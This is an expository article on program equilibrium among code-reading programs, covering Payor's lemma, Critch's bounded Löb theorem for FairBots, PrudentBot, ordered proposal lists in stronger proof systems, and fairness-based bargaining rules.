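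In his version for three programs, each program adopts P if it can prove that its own provable adoption would lead the other two to adopt P. For X the condition is □(□A → B ∧ C) → A. The proof removes one program at a time. If we assume that Z provably adopts P, X and Y are left with the two-program problem, which we have already solved, so they adopt P too. This implication is what Z had to prove, so Z adopts P, and so do X and Y.

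Payor also considers a shared mechanism, M, which could be a leader or a common procedure. Each program adopts P if it can prove that M activates. M activates if it can prove that all three programs would adopt P if M's activation were provable. He calls this the cleanest design he knows for groups, but warns that centralising the choice makes manipulation easier when the checking is unreliable.

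While writing the post, Payor realised that the core of these constructions resembles Löb's theorem, and he used the same device to prove the theorem itself. He had hoped the constructions would lead to results that Löb's theorem doesn't cover, but wrote that his explanation of why they might do so had broken down. In a later note he said he now thought they were better founded than the Löbian approach, but couldn't yet say why.

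### From proof to probability

The difference between the two approaches matters more when programs have to rely on probabilities. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), Demski argues that Payor's lemma still holds if we replace "provable" with "very probable". Löb's theorem fails under that change, which for a while seemed to rule out any probabilistic counterpart of the agreement between FairBots.

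Say that a program believes a sentence if it gives the sentence a probability above some threshold, such as 0.9. A program that believes both φ → ψ and φ may not believe ψ, because at that threshold the two beliefs only guarantee that ψ has a probability above 0.8. Löb's proof combines statements this way, so the guarantee weakens as the proof proceeds. Payor's proof combines statements inside the box only at line 2, where φ → (□φ → φ) is a logical truth. A sentence that follows from φ with certainty is at least as probable as φ, so the guarantee does not weaken at that step.

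Demski was unsure whether his assumptions about probability were consistent. A system that can express its own probabilities can also express a probabilistic version of the liar paradox, such as "this sentence has a probability below one half". Kumar answered that Christiano's logic, which was designed to handle such sentences, satisfies the rules that the lemma needs. He also derived that agents with different thresholds all cooperate when the evidence that the group will cooperate exceeds every member's threshold. But the probabilities in this logic are uncomputable, so no real program could use them exactly. Kumar later added that the framing of his post was "somewhat confused" and that readers shouldn't take it literally, though he stood by some of the intuitions.

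In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Demski still wants a probabilistic version because agreement through Löb's theorem can depend on whether a program reasons in PA or PA+1, which seems odd if one is confident that both are sound. He had not yet found a decision procedure based on Payor's lemma that works with probabilities. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic generalisation as a possibility.

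### Which proposal to test

For programs choosing a protocol, the variant shortens the argument and makes larger groups easier to handle. But Payor's lemma, like Löb's theorem, works equally well for P and Q, so X and Y still get 0 if they test different proposals.

Demski makes the same point about Critch's strategy, which is a fixed rule for a known game and needs a definition of "cooperation" before anyone can write the code. A comment on his post argues that no single agent can settle in advance what a coalition should hope for, so the members have to negotiate it while the coalition forms. This is harder in larger groups, because all the programmers have to put the same protocol into E. Payor's shared mechanism would let them write the protocol once, in M, but they would first have to agree on M.

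## Agreement with a limited search

Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma both describe programs whose searches may go on forever. A real program has to stop and return an action. So suppose that FairBot has a search bound k, meaning that it looks only for proofs of at most k symbols and falls back if it finds none. If X and Y are both FairBots with bound k, their code amounts to

A ↔ □ₖB and B ↔ □ₖA,

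where A again stands for "X adopts P" and B for "Y adopts P". Anyone could write these programs, and they always halt.

The bound matters even against the simplest opponents. Critch and colleagues consider a program that, unlike FairBot, cooperates unless it proves that the other will defect. With a bound of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because a proof that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 characters. With a bound of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. A FairBot with a bound of 10 likewise falls back on its default even against a program whose only instruction is "adopt P".

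When a FairBot faces another FairBot, the regress that leads most people to expect fallback becomes a problem of proof length. If X's proof about Y has to copy out and check Y's proof about X, and Y's proof has to do the same with X's, then each proof must be longer than the other, which is impossible.

Critch and colleagues describe two other lines of thought that mistakenly lead people to expect defection. In the first, people work down from k to smaller bounds, as they would solve a repeated game by starting from the last round. But X and Y play only once, and what X does depends on proofs of up to k symbols, not on what FairBots with smaller bounds would do. In the second, people conclude that both outcomes are possible, although only one can be, since the programs are deterministic and halt. They then reason that both searches must fail if the question is too hard for any short proof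 to settle, which is correct, but a short proof does exist.

### What each step costs in symbols

Critch proved in 2016 that two FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. His proof follows Löb's argument and counts the symbols used, which requires knowing how many symbols each of three operations takes.

- Joining two proofs. If φ → ψ has a proof of a symbols and φ has a proof of b symbols, then ψ has a proof of about a + b symbols. We write one proof after the other and add a line for ψ.
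- Specialising a general proof. A proof that something holds for every number k also gives a proof for any particular k. The extra cost comes from writing the number out, which takes about log k symbols. In binary, 10¹² has 40 digits and 10²⁴ has 80.
- Proving that a proof exists. If φ has a proof of m symbols, PA can go through it, confirm each step and conclude that φ has a proof of at most m symbols. Write h for the length of this second proof.

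"About" allows for constant factors and a few extra symbols. The length that specialising adds to a proof depends on the system's notation for numbers. If k could be written only as a row of k strokes, any proof that mentioned k would exceed the bound.

The third proof length, h, is the hardest to determine. Critch's general theorem lets h be any increasing computable function of m, but with stricter conditions on the search bound. He estimated that h is proportional to m for realistic proof systems. Critch and colleagues assume that h is at most e* times m, where e* is a "proof expansion constant". PA must also be able to prove the general statement □ₘφ → □ₕ□ₘφ about its own proofs. This is the limited version of □φ → □□φ, one of the three facts used to prove Löb's theorem.

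### The bounded theorem and its proof

Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with bound k both adopt P". In its simplest form, Critch's theorem states:

If PA ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□ₖp[k] → p[k]), then there is a number k₂ such that PA ⊢ ∀k > k₂ p[k].

The symbol ∀ means "for every". Critch calls the theorem parametric because it is Löb's theorem for a whole family of statements at once, with k as the parameter. The assumption requires a single proof that covers every k above k₁, and the conclusion provides a single proof that covers every k above k₂.

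For the proof, we choose a length m that depends on k and is much smaller than k, such as √k. The diagonal lemma again supplies a sentence that refers to itself, but now the sentence mentions only its short proofs: "if I have a proof of at most m symbols, then p[k]". In symbols,

Ψ[k] ↔ (□ₘΨ[k] → p[k]).

PA then proves each line of the table below for every sufficiently large k. The table leaves out "[k]" to save space.

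| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ → (□ₘΨ → p) | One half of the equivalence that defines Ψ |
| 2 | Line 1 has a proof of about log k symbols | Specialising a general proof to k |
| 3 | If □ₘΨ, then "□ₘΨ → p" has a proof of about m + log k symbols | Joining proofs |
| 4 | □ₘΨ → □ₕ□ₘΨ | PA can check a proof of m symbols |
| 5 | □ₘΨ → □ₙp, with n about m + h + log k | Joining the proofs in lines 3 and 4 |
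| 6 | □ₘΨ → □ₖp | n is smaller than k |
| 7 | □ₘΨ → p | Line 6 and the assumption □ₖp → p |
| 8 | Ψ | Line 7 and the other half of the equivalence |
| 9 | □ₘΨ | Specialising the proof of line 8 takes about log k symbols, fewer than m |
| 10 | p | Lines 7 and 9 |

The lengths matter in only two lines. Line 9 requires m to be larger than some multiple of log k, and line 6 requires m + h + log k to be smaller than k. If h is proportional to m, setting m to √k meets both requirements for large k. Suppose k is 10¹² and the expansion constant is 100. Then m is a million, h is 100 million, and n is about 101 million, or about 0.01% of the bound.

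The argument avoids the regress because neither X's proof about Y nor Y's proof about X has to contain the other, so both can be short. The assumption concerns proofs of up to k symbols, but the argument applies it only to a proof of n symbols, and no line copies out a proof of length k. The proof of line 10 covers all large k at once, so its length is fixed, and specialising it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols. When k rises from 10¹² to 10²⁴, the search bound grows a trillionfold, while the proof grows only because each mention of k has twice as many digits. For large enough k, the proof fits well within the bound.

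### Two FairBots with the same bound

Suppose first that X and Y are identical copies of FairBot with bound k, and let p[k] be "this program adopts P when it reads its own code". If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, the program finds it and adopts P, so □ₖp[k] → p[k]. PA can prove this implication for every k in a single proof, because the code is the same for every k except for the number. The bounded theorem then implies that p[k] holds for every k above some k₂, so for these k both programs adopt P and the payoffs are (3,2).

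If X and Y have different texts but the same bound, p[k] has to be "both programs adopt P". Turning a proof of this into a proof that Y adopts P takes a few more lines. The full theorem leaves room for those lines because its assumption may use a length smaller than k, such as k/2. If "both programs adopt P" has a proof of at most k/2 symbols, then for large k each program can find a proof about the other within its bound, so both adopt P. By the theorem, the programs again agree for all large k. Critch and colleagues use the same halving to show that a FairBot cooperates with a program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other cooperates".

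The argument that both programs will fall back instead of adopting the protocol fails with an unlimited search because PA can't prove that the search finds nothing. PA can prove this about a limited search, for any particular k, by checking that no text of at most k symbols is the proof in question. That isn't enough to make the argument work, because the theorem's assumption requires a single proof for all k, and checking the texts gives a different, longer proof for each k. The obvious way to cover all k at once is to assume that PA never proves a contradiction, which PA can't prove.

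The result also holds for programs that choose partly at random. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.95, that is at least 90%, or 90.25% with independent choices.

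### An unknown threshold

The theorem guarantees that k₂ exists, but its proof doesn't compute it. The value depends on the proof system, on the constants hidden in "about", and on the code of the two programs. The theorem doesn't determine whether the programs agree when k is below k₂. Two programmers who both set k to 10¹² know that their programs would agree if k were large enough, but not whether 10¹² is large enough.

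In September 2026, Levine listed as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of P may need, given a proof of □P → P with k symbols. A polynomial upper bound with explicit constants would, in his words, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He also asks for an explicit threshold for two FairBots in one specific system. This partly requires showing that the length comparisons in the proof, such as n < k, hold inside the system, because the system itself has to prove lines 6 and 9. As a first step, he suggests running a limited search in a weak proof system for two given programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for other pairs would show whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the programs' descriptions.

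The height-by-height calculation for unlimited searches doesn't help with limited ones because it doesn't account for proof length. Critch and colleagues ask for a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths at every box. They would use it to extend an existing program, which computes outcomes between unlimited searchers, to also compute the bound each search needs.

### A concrete system and a computer-checked proof

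Critch's theorem applies to any proof system with certain properties, including one concerning the estimated work of checking a proof. In a November 2026 paper, Duclaux and colleagues chose one specific system and proved that it has these properties. Their system is PA extended with symbols for the two actions. A proof is a tree of formulas, and its length is the number of symbols in the tree. Every proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and only finitely many proofs have at most k symbols, so □ₖ describes a finite search. The system uses binary numerals, so writing k takes about log k symbols.

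They proved that if φ has a proof of m symbols, the system can prove that fact in at most P(m) symbols, where P is a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is weaker than Critch's estimate, which is proportional to m. Doubling the length of a proof could multiply the number of symbols needed to check it by about 65,000, whereas Critch's estimate would only double it.

The weaker bound is enough because m only has to exceed a multiple of log k. We can take m = (log k)², which makes the bound on checking about (log k)³², and k eventually outgrows any fixed power of log k. The argument would fail with m = √k, since √k raised to the 16th power is k⁸, far more than k. It would also fail if the bound were exponential in m. Even if m were only c·log₂k, the bound would be 2 to the power c·log₂k, which equals kᶜ and exceeds k whenever c is greater than 1.

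If we ignore constant factors, (log₂k)³² stays below k only once k passes 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. If checking instead took 100 symbols for each symbol checked, with the same m, k would only have to pass about 20,000. These figures illustrate how much the degree of the polynomial matters, but they don't estimate the real threshold. It could be much lower than 10⁷⁷, because the degree of 16 gives only an upper limit on the number of symbols that checking takes.

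Duclaux and colleagues formalized all of this in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. The code contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. A first part of 23,000 lines defined the system and proved the bounded theorem on the assumption that the resources needed for checking have a suitable bound. Proving that assumption took another 96,000 lines, 60% of the total. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, while the human authors designed the definitions and the statements of the theorems. Because the kernel checks the proofs, a reader doesn't have to trust the agents, but does have to judge whether the ten basic definitions capture the intended programs and proof system.

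Some results hold at every bound k. For example, soundness alone guarantees that FairBot falls back against a program that never adopts P. Other results, including some that look trivial, hold only for sufficiently large k. To show that FairBot adopts P with a program that always does, Duclaux and colleagues use Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. The theorem doesn't give the proof's length, so the threshold for k is unknown even in this case. They settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, and the other nine depend on whether a proof that some search fails can fit within the bound.

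The bounded theorem also exposed a mistake in the earlier literature. Critch and colleagues describe a program meant to guard against exploitation. It defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the other defects", and otherwise cooperates. They ask, in an exercise marked as easy, what it does against a program that always cooperates, and their answer is that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k the program defects against everyone, as DefectBot does. Suppose it has a short proof that it will defect. Then "I cooperate" is false, so "if I cooperate, the other defects" is true whatever the other does, and a slightly longer proof establishes it. The program finds that proof and defects. A short proof that the program defects would therefore make it defect, and by the bounded theorem it does.

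### Running the programs

Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs do without running them. The search is finite, so a computer could complete it in principle, but they call this computationally impractical. For example, the search routine printed in Critch and colleagues' paper goes through texts in alphabetical order, using Python's 100 printable characters. There are 10²⁰ texts of exactly 10 characters, so checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. Even a proof that DefectBot defects needs more than 10 characters, and each further character multiplies the number of texts by 100.

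The bounded theorem, however, holds for any search order. Critch and colleagues note that if both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This is safe because each program still checks the proof before acting on it, so a wrong suggestion only wastes time. This is their reply to Oesterheld's argument that simulating the other program takes less computation than proving things about it. But the right proof depends on how the two programs are written. Trying a list of ready-made proofs is fast if the programmers follow a common standard, but programs that must deal with unfamiliar code need a more flexible search.

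Software for writing formal proofs already uses rules of thumb to guide its searches. Critch and colleagues propose building a FairBot on such software. They conjecture that two of these FairBots could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary home computer, and ask how much the two implementations could differ before the method fails.

Language models are now good enough at formal proof to make this idea more plausible. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, presents a Lean library of nine programs with handwritten proofs of all 45 outcomes between them. A pipeline of language-model agents then proved 40 of the 45 again without help. The pipeline can also turn a strategy described in ordinary language into a checked theorem about what the strategy does.

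These proofs are about the programs, but the programs don't find them. For example, a Lean theorem by Duclaux and colleagues shows that for large k a suitable proof exists in the programs' own system, but it doesn't give the proof itself. A running FairBot would need that proof, or a reason to accept a Lean theorem in its place.

Other researchers use language models instead of formal proof to interpret the code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write Python programs for games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program receives the other's code and can adapt to it, and the models wrote routines that parse the opponent's code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues have a language model read the opponent's code, write a program in response, and revise it using the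 resulting payoffs and software tests. The method worked on several simple coordination games and on a task in which agents gather food together on a grid. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) has players write their strategies in prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them.

Lin and colleagues justify the change by arguing that formal verification is undecidable in general and breaks on trivial differences in how code is written. Neither objection is decisive against a FairBot with a search bound. Because of undecidability, the search will miss some true facts about other programs, but it still ends, and FairBot then falls back. Trivial differences don't defeat FairBot the way they defeat programs that compare texts, although a differently written program may need a longer proof. Practical experience supports their argument better. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator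 Game*, analysing other programs proved so fragile in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament gave the programs a safe way to simulate each other instead.

A program that relies on a language model's reading loses FairBot's guarantee that it never cooperates alone, since the model can misread code or be misled by code written to deceive it. It is also unclear whether the bounded theorem would carry over. Critch and colleagues write that its proof requires a reasoner to have a language that can express numbers and computable functions, a way to derive new beliefs from old ones, and the ability to represent those derivations and the resources they take. They see some reason to expect highly general reasoners to meet these requirements. But the argument also needs those resources to stay within limits like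 the ones in the table, and nobody has measured them for a language model reading another program's code.

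## Searching through several proposals in order

If X proposes only P and Y proposes only Q, both searches fail however long they run, because neither program ever adopts the protocol that the other proposes. Both programs then get 0, although either protocol would have given each of them at least 2.

The obvious remedy is for X to look for a proof that Y adopts P and, if there is none, look for a proof that Y adopts Q. But X can't start the second search until the first ends, and an unlimited search that finds nothing never ends. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this problem in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014) by letting programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether a proof exists. Limiting the search would also make it end, but then the lengths of the proofs would matter too. The programs below use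 an oracle.

X now has three possible actions, so describing it takes three formulas. Write p for "there is a proof that Y adopts P" and q for "there is a proof that Y adopts Q". X adopts P if p is true, adopts Q if q is true and p is false, and falls back if both are false. The outcome is still unique because the fixed-point theorem covers any number of formulas that refer to one another, as *A primer on provability logic* explains. A computer can always work out the outcome, but the general problem is PSPACE-complete, so the running time may grow exponentially with the length of the formulas. The lists in this section are short enough to work through by hand.

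### Why a list fails when every search runs in PA

Suppose that every search runs in PA, and that X tries P and then Q, while Y accepts only Q. Since Q is the only protocol that both accept, we might expect them to agree on it.

X and Y don't both adopt Q. Y adopts Q only if PA proves that X adopts Q. X reaches Q only after its search for P has failed, so the proof would have to show that a search in PA finds nothing. PA can't prove this, for the same reason that it can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. In that case the missing proof did no harm because neither program's action depended on it, but Y needs the proof about X to adopt Q.

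The heights from the earlier calculation give a shorter argument. At height 0 every search succeeds, so every program adopts the first proposal on its list. PA proves only statements that are true at every height, so it cannot prove that a program of this kind adopts its second proposal or any later one.

A puzzle with three programs shows how much this rules out. Add a third protocol, R, and let all three programs accept all three protocols, but in different orders:

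- The first program tries P, then Q, then R.
- The second tries Q, then R, then P.
- The third tries R, then P, then Q.

If every search runs in PA, each program agrees with a copy of itself, but any two different programs fall back, even though each would have accepted any of the three protocols. The first two programs choose (P,Q) at height 0 and (Q,P) at height 1. Since neither program has made the same choice at both heights, all the searches fail from height 2 onwards.

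A list that runs entirely in PA does help against simpler opponents. If Y's only instruction is "adopt Q", PA proves from Y's code that Y adopts Q, and X adopts Q after failing to find a proof that Y adopts P. The problem arises only when the other program's choice also depends on finding a proof.

### PrudentBot's check in a stronger system

The remedy is to run the later search in a stronger system, one that can prove that the earlier search fails. Barasz and colleagues had already used this idea in the Prisoner's Dilemma, to stop their program from cooperating with opponents that cooperate unconditionally. Their PrudentBot cooperates if two searches both succeed:

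- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3 instead of 2. FairBot and another PrudentBot each pass both tests, and in each case both programs cooperate.

The second test has to run in PA+1 because PA+1 can prove that FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot, and PA can't. Both programs defect because they find no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. If both tests ran in PA, two PrudentBots would each fail the other's second test and defect.

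The stronger system in the second test adds no risk, because PrudentBot still cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Barasz and colleagues point out that a much higher PA+n in that test would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents just as safely.

They also proved that PrudentBot needs a third party such as DefectBot. Suppose a program's condition concerns only how the opponent acts towards the program itself. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. The program's condition then can't distinguish FairBot from an opponent that always cooperates, so the program can't cooperate with one and defect against the other.

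### Raising the proof level with each proposal

For a list of proposals, the corresponding rule is to look for agreement on proposal i in PA+i. X then works as follows:

1. If PA+1 proves that Y adopts P, adopt P.
2. Otherwise, if PA+2 proves that Y adopts Q, adopt Q.
3. Otherwise, fall back.

To calculate outcomes height by height, we need to know when a search in PA+n succeeds. The axioms that PA+n adds to PA are true only from height n upwards, so heights below n don't affect the search. It succeeds at height k if the statement holds at every height from n to k−1. If k is n or less, there are no such heights, and the search succeeds automatically. A search in PA+1 therefore always succeeds at heights 0 and 1, and a search in PA+2 at heights 0, 1 and 2.

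The table gives the choices of X and Y, in that order, with a dash for the fallback. From height 3 onwards nothing changes.

| X's searches | Y's searches | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P in PA | Q in PA | P, Q | –, – | –, – | –, – | (0,0) |
| P in PA+1, then Q in PA+2 | Q in PA+2 | P, Q | P, Q | Q, Q | Q, Q | (2,3) |
| P in PA, then Q in PA | Q in PA | P, Q | Q, – | –, – | –, – | (0,0) |
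| P in PA+1, then Q in PA+2 | Q in PA+1, then P in PA+2 | P, Q | P, Q | Q, P | –, – | (0,0) |

The first row is the case in which each program insists on its own protocol.

In the second row, Y refuses P and X's levels rise. At height 1 both searches still succeed automatically, so X adopts P and Y adopts Q. At height 2, X's search for P fails because Y adopted Q at height 1. X then searches for Q, which succeeds automatically because there are no lower heights to check with PA+2. Y adopts Q as well. At height 3, each program's search succeeds because the other adopted Q at height 2. The same happens at every greater height, so both programs adopt Q.

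We can also follow the argument inside PA+2. Y's code shows that Y never adopts P. PA+2 has an axiom that PA+1 is consistent, so it can prove that X's search for P in PA+1 finds nothing. X therefore adopts Q if PA+2 proves that Y does, and Y adopts Q if PA+2 proves that X does. This is a Löbian circle in PA+2, so PA+2 proves that both programs adopt Q.

In the third row, the lists are the same but every search runs in PA, and the programs no longer agree on a protocol. At height 1, X has moved on to Q, but Y checks height 0, where X adopted P, and falls back. At height 2, X falls back too because Y has.

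Raising only X's levels wouldn't be enough. If Y in the second row looked for Q in PA, it would also look back at height 0 and give up. Both programs have to look for Q in a system strong enough to prove that X has finished with P. Programs with mismatched levels can therefore miss an agreement that both would accept.

### Lists in opposite orders

In the last row of the table, both programs accept both protocols and raise their levels correctly, but they still fail to agree. Each tries its preferred protocol first, P for X and Q for Y. Both first searches have failed by height 2, so there X tries Q and Y tries P. X's second search fails because it needs Y to adopt Q at height 2, where Y adopts P instead. Y's second search fails in the same way.

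PA+2 proves that both first searches fail. It follows within PA+2 that X can only adopt Q or fall back and Y can only adopt P or fall back, so their choices can't match. Repeating the searches doesn't help if each program keeps its order. X would try P, Q, P, Q at successive levels while Y tried Q, P, Q, P, so they would try different protocols at every level.

The same calculation works for longer lists. Suppose each program has a proposal at every level, starting from PA+1. At height 1, each adopts the first proposal on its list. If these differ, each adopts its second at height 2, and so on, until both adopt the same proposal. From then on, each finds that the other has adopted that proposal at every relevant height, so both keep it. The programs therefore agree on the first proposal that has the same position in both lists. If there is no such proposal, they fall back.

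So two programs can fail to agree even when their lists contain the same proposals. If each author puts all the protocols in a random order, the programs agree half the time with two protocols, two-thirds of the time with three, and about 63% of the time with many. Adding more protocols doesn't bring the chance close to 100%, because each protocol is then less likely to be in the same place in both lists.

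Authors are more likely to order the proposals by preference than at random. This can work well if both lists have the same proposal in the middle. Suppose two programs have to divide 10 coins, each getting at least 1, and get nothing if they disagree. X first proposes 9 coins for itself and 1 for Y, then 8 and 2, and so on down to 1 and 9. Y also starts with 9 coins for itself and works down. Both programs propose 5 coins each at the fifth place in their lists, in PA+5. In the game with P and Q, there is no middle proposal, so the two lists never have the same proposal at the same place. This also happens with the coins if the authors leave out the even split.

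If both programs follow the same order, they always agree on the first proposal that both accept. But the people who write the programs then have to agree on an order, and in the game with P and Q, the order determines which of them gets 3.

### The gain from refusing everything but a favourite

Suppose the authors do have a common order, with P first. If both programs accept both protocols, they agree on P in PA+1 and the payoffs are (3,2). Y's author can do better by deleting P from Y's list. X then fails to find agreement on P and moves on to Q, so Y gets 3 instead of 2, as the second row of the table above shows.

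X's author could try the same thing and delete Q. These are the four possible results, with P in PA+1 and Q in PA+2 throughout:

| | Y accepts both | Y refuses P |
|---|---|---|
| **X accepts both** | (3,2) | (2,3) |
| **X refuses Q** | (3,2) | (0,0) |

X never gains by refusing Q. If Y accepts both protocols, the programs agree on P anyway, and if Y refuses P, refusing Q gets X 0 instead of 2. If X's author reasons this way, they will let X accept both. Y's author, expecting that, will make Y refuse P. Putting X's favourite first in the common order can therefore favour Y.

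In a second equilibrium, X refuses Q and Y accepts both. If Y's author expects X to refuse Q, then refusing P would lower Y's payoff by 2, so Y should accept both. Each author would like to be the one who refuses, but if both refuse, both get 0. The original disagreement about P and Q becomes a disagreement about which program should be flexible. Reading the code doesn't help, because the programs read each other only after the authors have submitted them.

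Longer lists make refusing proposals more profitable. In the coin game, Y gets 5 if both programs offer every split in order of preference. Suppose Y instead proposes only 1 coin for X and 9 for Y, which it seeks in PA+9. X fails on its first eight proposals and agrees to the ninth. X could protect itself by ending its list at the even split, but then it would get nothing from a program that accepts only splits that give it at least 6. X's author has to weigh the risk of a bad deal against the risk of no deal, unless X follows a rule that leaves Y nothing to gain by refusing.

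Whether Y benefits from refusing also depends on which programs it is likely to meet. Barasz and colleagues show that no program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. If two proof-based programs of the kind they study ever behave differently, some third program cooperates with the first and defects against the second. In the game with protocols, a program could fall back against any program that refuses P, even when it would otherwise accept Q. This would reduce Y's payoff from refusing P, but it would also reduce the punishing program's payoff by 2.

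### Games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only pair of actions that both players prefer to mutual defection, so a program needs only one proposal. Most of the theory is about this game, and Duclaux and colleagues still use it as their running example. They expect more complex games to require increasingly automated proof search. Levine thinks nearly all possible designs for mutually transparent programs are unexplored.

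The construction works in any two-player game. The fallback is an equilibrium of the base game, and the proposal is any pair of actions that both players prefer to it. Each program plays its part in the proposal if PA proves that the other will play its part, and otherwise plays its part in the equilibrium. By the usual Löbian argument, two such programs carry out the proposal. Neither player gains by switching to another program, because the new program either carries out the proposal too or faces the other player's equilibrium action, against which it can get at most the equilibrium payoff. Every outcome that both players prefer to some equilibrium can therefore be a proposal, and larger games often have many such outcomes.

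The Prisoner's Dilemma also has more than one attractive outcome if the payoffs are different. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 instead of 3, while the cooperator still gets 0. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 2. But if the players could arrange for exactly one of them to defect, with each equally likely to be the defector, each would get 5 on average. Ordinary players who randomise independently can't arrange this. They do best by each cooperating with probability 4/7, which gives each an average of about 3.29.

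Proof-based programs can reach 5 without a shared coin. Each author tosses a private coin to choose between two programs. X's two candidates act differently at height 0, where PA is contradictory: the first cooperates there and the second defects. PA is consistent, so neither program acts on this instruction, but Y's program can still look for a proof of "if PA is inconsistent, X cooperates" and use the result as a signal. Y's first candidate cooperates if the signal is cooperation, and its second cooperates if the signal is defection. Both of X's candidates do the opposite of what Y does, so exactly one player defects, and which one depends on whether the two coins match.

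Signals of this kind, spread over more heights, can produce any mixture of outcomes in any game with finitely many actions. For example, X and Y could use them to adopt P half the time and Q half the time, which gives each an average payoff of 2.5. But this works only if Y's author knows how to read the signals, so the authors have to agree on the code instead of the coin.

In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, the players also have a reason to break the arrangement, because a player who submits DefectBot gets 10 against both of X's candidates. There is an equilibrium that gives each player 5, but it requires the players to draw their programs at random from an infinite family. Each program in the family tests the opponent against simpler programs in the family, much as PrudentBot tests opponents against DefectBot, and there is no limit to how many layers of tests a program may have. With any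 fixed limit on the layers, no equilibrium between deterministic programs gives either player more than 2.

With three players, even agreement between two of them can be a problem. Suppose three pirates each propose a division of ten coins. If at least two proposals match, the pirates divide the coins that way. Otherwise, the coins go overboard. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by agreeing to cut out the third. If the pirates plan to take 4, 3 and 3, the second and third can switch to 5 each. The first can then offer one of them 6 and keep 4. The same problem arises when the players submit programs that read each other's code, because two players can always switch together to programs that prove agreement on a split that suits them both. Barasz and colleagues list bargaining among coalitions as an open problem and note that it is harder to imagine three programs dividing a prize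 by majority than two programs agreeing to cooperate.

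## Agreeing on a split when ideas of fairness differ

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a rule that falls between accepting every deal that beats the fallback and insisting on one's favourite deal.

Yudkowsky's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played four times by programs that can read each other's code. In each round, both programs get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over four rounds, mutual cooperation gives each program 12 and mutual defection gives each 8. Suppose Y insists on defecting in one round while X cooperates in all four, which gives X 9 and Y 14. X would get 1 more by accepting than it would from mutual defection. He thinks X should still refuse, because otherwise every program that reads X's code will offer it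 only this deal.

Now suppose Y's idea of fairness differs only slightly from X's, so that X's fair split is (12,12) and Y's is (11,13). If X accepted (11,13), other programs would have an incentive to adopt ideas of fairness that favour themselves. Accepting (10,11) creates no such incentive, because Y gets 11, less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing with X. Y can accept (10,11) on the same grounds, since X gets 10, less than the 11 that Y considers fair for X. The deal is unfair by both standards, but both programs do better than they would at (8,8).

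In the comments, Stuart Armstrong simplified this so that each side gets exactly what the other considers that side's fair share, here (11,12). A program's fairness point is the outcome it considers fair. Each program accepts any feasible split that gives the other no more than its own fairness point would, and the two programs carry out the best split that both accept.

The rule is meant for programs that use different definitions of fairness, and it doesn't determine what is fair. One well-known definition, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains over the fallback. Measuring one player's payoffs on a different scale doesn't change that outcome. Theorists have also proposed other definitions.

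### The rule applied to P and Q

Suppose X and Y can use a shared random draw and agree to waste part of the gain. X thinks the fair protocol is P, which pays (3,2), and Y thinks it is Q, which pays (2,3). X accepts any split that gives Y at most 2, and Y accepts any split that gives X at most 2. The best split that meets both conditions is (2,2). The programs can reach it by adopting P with probability 40% and Q with probability 40%, and falling back otherwise.

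A fair coin between P and Q would have given each program 2.5, so they lose a fifth of the total by disagreeing. Y even refuses (3,2), which would give X one more and Y the same 2. The next table shows why, with the two programs' fairness points as the rows and columns and the outcomes in the cells.

| | Y thinks (2.5,2.5) fair | Y thinks (2,3) fair |
|---|---|---|
| **X thinks (2.5,2.5) fair** | (2.5,2.5) | (2,2.5) |
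| **X thinks (3,2) fair** | (2.5,2) | (2,2) |

X's payoff is the same in both rows because it depends only on Y's idea of fairness. If X's author replaces the even split with (3,2), X gains nothing and Y loses 0.5. Averaging the two fairness points would waste nothing, but X would then gain from the change. Against a Y that thinks the even split is fair, X would get 2.75 by claiming (3,2) and 2.5 by claiming the even split.

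The rule also removes Y's gain from refusing P, because an X that thinks P fair no longer moves on to Q.

The waste grows with the disagreement. If the programs divide 10 coins and X claims 7 while Y claims 6, X gets 4, Y gets 3, and they throw away the other 3. The waste equals the amount by which the claims exceed 10. If each claims all 10 coins, neither gets any.

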